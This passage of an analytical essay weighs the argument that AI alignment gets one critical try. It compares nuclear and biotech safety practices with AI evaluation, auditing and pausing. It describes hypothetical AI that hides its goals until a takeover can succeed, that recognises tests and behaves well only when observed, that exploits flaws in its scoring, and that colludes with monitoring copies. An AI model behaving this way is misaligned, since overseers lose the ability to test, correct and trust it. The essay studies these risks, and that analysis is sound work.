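Christiano is still worried because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, was more hopeful on this point. He expected many commercial uses to depend on alignment, since nobody could run a power grid with an AI that kept doing unsafe things. He also thought AI might try to deceive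 people before it was good at deception, which would give people several chances to respond.

Yudkowsky answers that people will learn something, but the question is whether they will learn enough. He had already written in his 2022 list that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". France learned a great deal from the First World War and NASA from its earlier probes, but neither learned enough. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who tells a painter worried about covering the rent that selling paintings brings in money.

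This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of learning settles the matter. But the dispute then depends on how much learning is needed and how much to expect, and neither side can say what those amounts are.

In the debate below his review, Barak argued that developers will learn a lot because AI will gain power gradually. He wrote that there will be many generations of Bob. The early ones will do short programming jobs, later ones will manage teams, and one may eventually run a town. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks that if people fail, they will have missed many chances to succeed.

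Earlier in the same debate, Yudkowsky had objected that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize", because even if the steps are small, one of them crosses from failures that people survive to failures that they do not. Another participant replied that crossing a line does not always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

This line matters mainly if an AI would wait to attempt a takeover until it expected to win. An AI that wanted power and understood its position would have good reason to behave well until then. Barak doubts that a model would care only about taking over and also be content to leave the attempt to a later generation of models. An AI that feared being replaced by a more powerful one might even make an attempt with a 10% chance of success, which would probably give people a warning.

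### Four ways AI could gain decisive power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to define a first critical try precisely. He ties it to the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on AI choosing not to do this, rather than on its being unable to.

Carlsmith points out that having one chance is not alarming in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try that relies on the water not being poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also get some complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. The important claim is therefore that AI offers no such practice, and this claim needs its own argument.

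Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage:

| Who could take over | What it would take | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| A group of AIs working together | All of them try, and they can coordinate | Block their communication, and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Many AIs acting separately within a short time | Enough of them seek power at about the same time | Very hard, since blocking communication is not enough |
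| Many AIs acting separately over a long time | Enough of them seek power, one after another | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

He thinks people can and should prevent the first kind. But the best protection against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs, for example in defending computer networks, and those might then be able to take over together. Even AIs that never communicate might try to take over at the same time if a war or natural disaster gave them all an opening, or if one saw another try.

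Yudkowsky and Soares reply that using AIs to police each other is itself a plan that gets only one real test. That is true, but the four kinds still matter because each leads to disaster under different conditions. The first does so if a single system has bad goals, whereas the second does so only if a whole group of systems has bad goals and cooperates.

A first critical try is also unlikely to be the last, since developers would go on to build more powerful systems. If each of 20 systems had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

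1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The true figure would be lower if the systems shared strengths and weaknesses, because surviving the first would then be evidence that the others were safe.

Both sides in a conflict may need to succeed the first time. Germany had only one chance to break through the Ardennes in 1940, and it succeeded. An AI trying to seize power also could not fully rehearse its attempt, so it might well fail. But a failed attempt would not necessarily prevent later ones.

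Carlsmith has since moved closer to Yudkowsky's description of the problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he calls the most fundamental difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers cannot safely test whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to go rogue. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), he considers AIs that refuse certain actions whatever the consequences, but concedes that such refusals would not by themselves ensure that the AIs' motives hold up on the first safety-critical try.

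### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that people will face such a test. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

They separate capability, meaning what an AI can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They expect capabilities to keep growing. Yudkowsky assumes that power will follow and tries to make powerful AI safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power in the first place. The tools they suggest are mostly familiar ones:

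- audits before and after a system goes into use;
- monitoring that calls in a human when something unusual happens;
- "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each system only the access its task requires;
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set limit.

They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions to AI slowly. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Markets can reward this caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for safety and did well, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the market did not reward caution in social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a particular product.

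This account is weakest on deception. An AI that was biding its time would pass every test in a minor role, and that record would help it get a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deceit. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that reading an AI's mind would help, but say that any such method depends on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, which nobody can test safely.

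The essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it needs separate analysis. This is a large gap, because armed forces are among the organisations most likely to give AI real power quickly, and a rival's progress may push them to do so before they trust it.

If Yudkowsky is right, governments should keep the most powerful AI in as few hands as possible or stop its development. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They favour spreading AI widely and strengthening defences, though they acknowledge that spreading it could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if one is possible.

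### How well results have carried over so far

Ordinary AI products have often passed their tests and then failed in use. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had expected conversations to last only a few turns.

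In both failures, developers missed differences between tests and real use that seem obvious afterwards, as Yudkowsky would expect. But people also noticed the failures, survived them and learned from them, which fits his critics' expectations. The failures provide little evidence about deception, because neither system was trying to pass its tests.

Evidence about stronger training is more relevant. In the debate with Barak, one participant noted that models often look well behaved after a little training towards a goal, then exploit flaws in the scoring when developers train them harder. Barak agreed that behaviour can get worse with scale but expects developers to notice if they keep measuring. He does not believe a method could work one day and fail completely after a little more training.

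Measurement becomes less reliable if a model can detect when someone is testing it. Barak lists situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its circumstances, among the subjects alignment researchers now study, along with scheming and collusion between models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

The rule of three shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 tests. If the tests are just like real use, the chance of bad behaviour on each occasion is at most about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Suppose instead that the model may have recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in them for that reason. Only the other 300 then count as evidence, and the bound rises to 3/300, or 1%. If it may have recognised all of them, the tests give no bound. A stronger model would probably recognise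 more tests, so a clean record would become weaker evidence as the stakes rose.

Salk was misled about whether poliovirus could survive his treatment because his measurements stopped before the dangerous range began. An AI system that recognizes a test poses a different problem because it could behave differently when observed, which the virus could not do.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor make the clearest predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI became decisively better at either, that would undermine their claim that human abilities are already near the limit at these tasks. So would the rapid adoption of AI for high-stakes decisions, which they call a key thing to track. They class catastrophic misalignment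 as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is.

Barak expects that if AI systems tend to act covertly, people will see it in laboratories or in everyday use well before AI could kill everyone. Discovering that a widely used model had concealed its own goals through several generations would be strong evidence against his view. He also assumes that future systems will be larger versions of current ones. If they needed a completely different design, he would trust today's lessons less, but also expect superintelligence to arrive later.

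Barak asked what present-day evidence would reassure the other side. One critic replied that models should almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, such as not lying in their written reasoning or not deleting a user's entire codebase. The critic would also accept a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. But even this would probably not change the critic's overall view, because harder problems would remain.

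Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the book on these grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of doing work that will destroy the world, but their objection has force. If no safe test can show what a superintelligence would do, then no safe test can prove Yudkowsky wrong about it. His opponents face the same limit, because they could not prove in advance that their methods would work.

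The steps leading up to that event are easier to test. The most useful evidence may be about what kind of failure training tends to produce. If misaligned models are usually erratic or cheat on their scores, people should be able to survive the failures and correct them. Yudkowsky's description of the problem is much more accurate if training often produces models that seek power and hide it.

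## Which practices carry over to AI

A practice from the historical cases should work for AI only if AI shares the condition that made it work before. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) already use versions of several of these practices, so there is some experience to judge them by.

### Measured steps

Fermi's team could take small, safe steps because each reading helped predict the next and *k* had a known danger point.

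AI companies use capability thresholds in a similar way. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for these abilities before release and adds safeguards if the model comes close to a threshold. These tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, but they can't be used to predict what the next model will be able to do.

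The closest AI equivalent to Fermi's neutron counts is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

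A steady doubling time for AI time horizons looks like the straight line on Fermi's graph, but each measurement is far less precise than Fermi's were. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this seemed much too low, she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after the previous leader had managed about five. But the new model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fermi's early readings, by contrast, put the critical point at layer 52, and it turned out to be at about layer 56.

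The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another reanalysis, found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's measure is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

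METR's benchmark may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from the benchmark with data from inside two companies. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. METR itself found that models had weaknesses on tasks where success is hard to check automatically. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

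Even a perfect measure of time horizon would not show how long a horizon is dangerous. Nobody knows whether an AI that could escape human control would have a time horizon of a week or a decade.

If companies keep testing at the same intervals, models may also change more between tests, because capabilities seem to be advancing faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises a METR study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

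### Safety cases instead of calculation

The physicists who ruled out a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere could assume the highest possible rate of fusion in their calculation. No accepted theory sets a similar limit on what a more capable AI could do, or gives the probability that training will produce dangerous goals.

Developers can offer a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They might argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The first claim is the easiest to test, but it will no longer hold once models become strong enough. To support the second, developers can make pessimistic assumptions, as the physicists did, by treating the model as hostile and asking experts to attack the safeguards in its place. They still have to guess how much better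 the model might be at this than the experts.

A review by METR (2026) shows how such an argument can go wrong. METR examined the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. The designers of Castle Bravo made a similar mistake when they left out a reaction.

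The formula that Ord and his colleagues proposed shows how much such flaws matter. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that one case in ten has a serious flaw, and that a model with a flawed case has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

which is 100 times the stated risk.

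Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that governments should not yet make AI development depend on safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), he writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under pressure to produce confusing arguments and then carry on "with a stamp of approval". He points out that blocking a dangerous model's release does not prevent other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

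These are good reasons not to treat a safety case as proof, but writing one is still worthwhile because it gives critics something specific to challenge. METR could identify the missing possibility because Anthropic had set out its reasoning.

### Independent barriers and numerical targets

Sandia's strong links and weak links can protect a nuclear weapon in a fire because a fire doesn't look for ways around them. Their calculated reliability also depends on the barriers failing independently. Both conditions are doubtful for an AI that might work against its barriers.

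Developers can limit which tools a model may use, monitor its actions and train it to refuse harmful requests. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts and do so independently, both fail once in a million. But suppose that a model able to get past one barrier can get past the other half the time, because both tasks need the same skills. The chance that both fail is then

1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

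or 500 times higher. If a second copy of the same model does the monitoring, the two may share a blind spot or even cooperate.

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model elsewhere, and the developer cannot get it back. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that one group of researchers saw no direct nuclear parallel to weight theft, which could undermine attempts to control AI by controlling computer chips. A barrier around the weights is therefore especially valuable, and engineers can build much of it from ordinary computer and physical security without first understanding how the model thinks.

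Numerical targets are easy to set for AI. Hatz describes a proposal, borrowed from nuclear regulation, to require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits. Engineers could never crash-test a weapon the three million times needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, but they could run that many short tests on a model. The results would apply only to situations like those tested, and only if the model did not behave better because it recognised that it was being tested.

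The scale of use makes the targets harder to meet. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail 1,000 times a day. Most of those failures might be harmless, but every copy has the same fault, so one unusual trigger could affect them all at once. Walske could add up the risks of 10,000 weapons because he treated each as a separate device, which nobody can do for copies of one model. A target might still help, as his did, because engineers would have to admit what they cannot show.

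### Outside checking

An effective checker needs expertise, access and the authority to hold up the work, which the outside scientists lacked during Apollo.

AI evaluators have been gaining access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Apart from what the report noted, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions.

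METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was less open. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance to make such differences clear. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to the second, where auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on what the company told them and examine the whole organisation. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

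That would not rule out deception by the company's model, which could leave both an honest company and its auditors wrong about what the company has built.

Independence is another weak point. Brundage and his colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to stop shopping for favourable auditors, and a separate body to audit the auditors. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have a stake in the growth of auditing.

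Outside checkers mostly lack authority. In 2023 the British government founded an institute to test frontier models, and other governments followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would make companies give resident evaluators roughly the access employees have. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei also thinks the government should be able to block a model's release, or even its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

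Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports all of this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he warns that officials would have to make disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Checkers also need to hear about near misses. One study that Hatz reviews recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events they must report. The nuclear record supports this, since the official list of weapon accidents left out some serious near misses.

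### Pausing

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA was short and narrow, and it came from the leaders of a small field that depended on public money. Few of these conditions hold for AI.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees were asking for the means to slow down later. Most of them could not halt their employers' work, whereas Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments.

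Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

In November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading publicly.

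Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial". He explained, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic might be using the time for later stages of training that it would have had to do anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety.

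Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that he calls this "a control rod".

A waiting period is more like delayed neutrons than a control rod, which lowers *k*. A waiting period lengthens the time between one generation and the next, as delayed neutrons did in Chicago. Delayed neutrons stop helping beyond prompt criticality, and a waiting period likewise helps little if research can advance almost as fast without the newest model. Gould and Bostock found that the resulting delay is short because researchers carry on with an older model that is only slightly worse.

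*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies can use for capabilities research. Companies would disclose how they use their computers, and independent auditors would check. In one example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed capacity goes to serving customers.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
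|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
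| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Runaway progress driven by AI research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The pretraining delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates that effect. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep complying with them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

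Only the cap comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. The estimates agree fairly well, but this only weakly confirms them, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other figures come from that group.

Companies that try to slow down together may also face legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. The biologists of 1974 were mostly university scientists and did not need one.

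People disagree about whether to attempt a full pause. Lifland wants one as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice.

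A pause also has to leave researchers safer when it ends. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the abilities to build AI safely and to judge its risks. Joe Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. During and after the 1974 pause, biologists designed weakened bacteria and tested them in mice. AI researchers would need to make comparable progress on safety.

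### Strict rules first, looser rules later

The NIH began with strict rules for recombinant DNA and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. AI companies have mostly worked in the opposite order. Their frameworks require few safeguards for weak models and more as models become more capable. This approach is dangerous unless developers can recognise each capability threshold before they pass it.

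The frameworks have been both loosened and tightened. Anthropic's first, published in 2023, promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web. Seven months later its chief executive was calling for more caution, and in November the company said that its next generation of models would have to meet a higher standard of alignment and security. The NIH relaxed its rules as the hazard came to look smaller, whereas Anthropic loosened its commitment while models were growing more capable.

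Amodei's proposed waiting period would also start short, and an agency could lengthen it. He wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. An approach closer to the NIH's would begin with a long wait and let companies earn a shorter one.

Copying the NIH fully would still be difficult. The laboratory strain that biologists used stayed much the same from year to year, so they could keep relying on an experiment that showed it was harmless. A test on one AI model provides much weaker evidence about its successor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Evidence could then justify looser restrictions on one model without loosening them for the next.

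### Whether nuclear analogies mislead

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for work that explicitly drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 publications. The publications covered the early development of nuclear technology, military strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, and their materials are hard to make and can be detected. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is easy to copy and hard to find. AI is also changing faster, and governments have no shared experience like Hiroshima to convince them of the danger.

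Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study in the review, the Soviets did so because they believed the plan would preserve American dominance, and an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would look equally unfair to its rivals.

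Inspectors can monitor uranium because it is a physical material. Software isn't, so several researchers have suggested monitoring advanced computer chips instead. One of them, Mauricio Baker, argues that governments could then verify AI agreements about as well as they have verified some nuclear ones. Others caution that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium.

A weakness of Hatz's defence is that the analogy can never fail if similarities and differences both count as lessons. Her review does not test whether people who used the analogy made better decisions. It also favours the analogy by including only work that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The authors she reviews acknowledge other limits, including that nuclear history happened only once and that nobody can see how it would have gone under different policies.

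Analogies are most likely to mislead when people borrow an institution without the condition that made it work. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz finds that most detailed studies of the idea stress its limits, including the agency's trouble enforcing its rules. Comparing engineering practices avoids some of these problems, because engineers can directly check conditions such as whether two barriers are independent.

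### Ranking the practices

The table ranks the practices by how well AI meets the conditions they need.

| Rank | Practice | Main reason for its place | Main objection to its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside checking | Laws can provide access and authority, and basic audits need no new science | Westover fears that approval will give cover to dangerous work |
| 2 | Independent barriers | Engineers already know how to secure weights and limit access | A capable model might defeat several barriers at once |
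| 3 | Measured steps | Developers can test each model before going further, but no one knows where the danger begins | Barak expects many warnings and would probably rank this higher |
| 4 | Strict rules, relaxed on evidence | Governments could impose them, but evidence about one model soon goes out of date | Strict rules could hand the lead to less careful developers |
| 5 | Pausing | Competition is intense, and the law may discourage agreements | Lifland thinks a pause is urgent and possible |
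| 6 | Numerical targets | Nobody can verify them for rare catastrophes | Walske's limits improved weapon design without being verifiable |
| 7 | Calculation | No accepted theory limits the risk | Safety cases keep some of its benefits |

A practice that is easy to carry over to AI may not provide enough protection. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would add up to 84 days.

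Häggström would therefore prioritize a pause, however hard it is to arrange. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small" without a halt. Lifland replies that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because he doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence.
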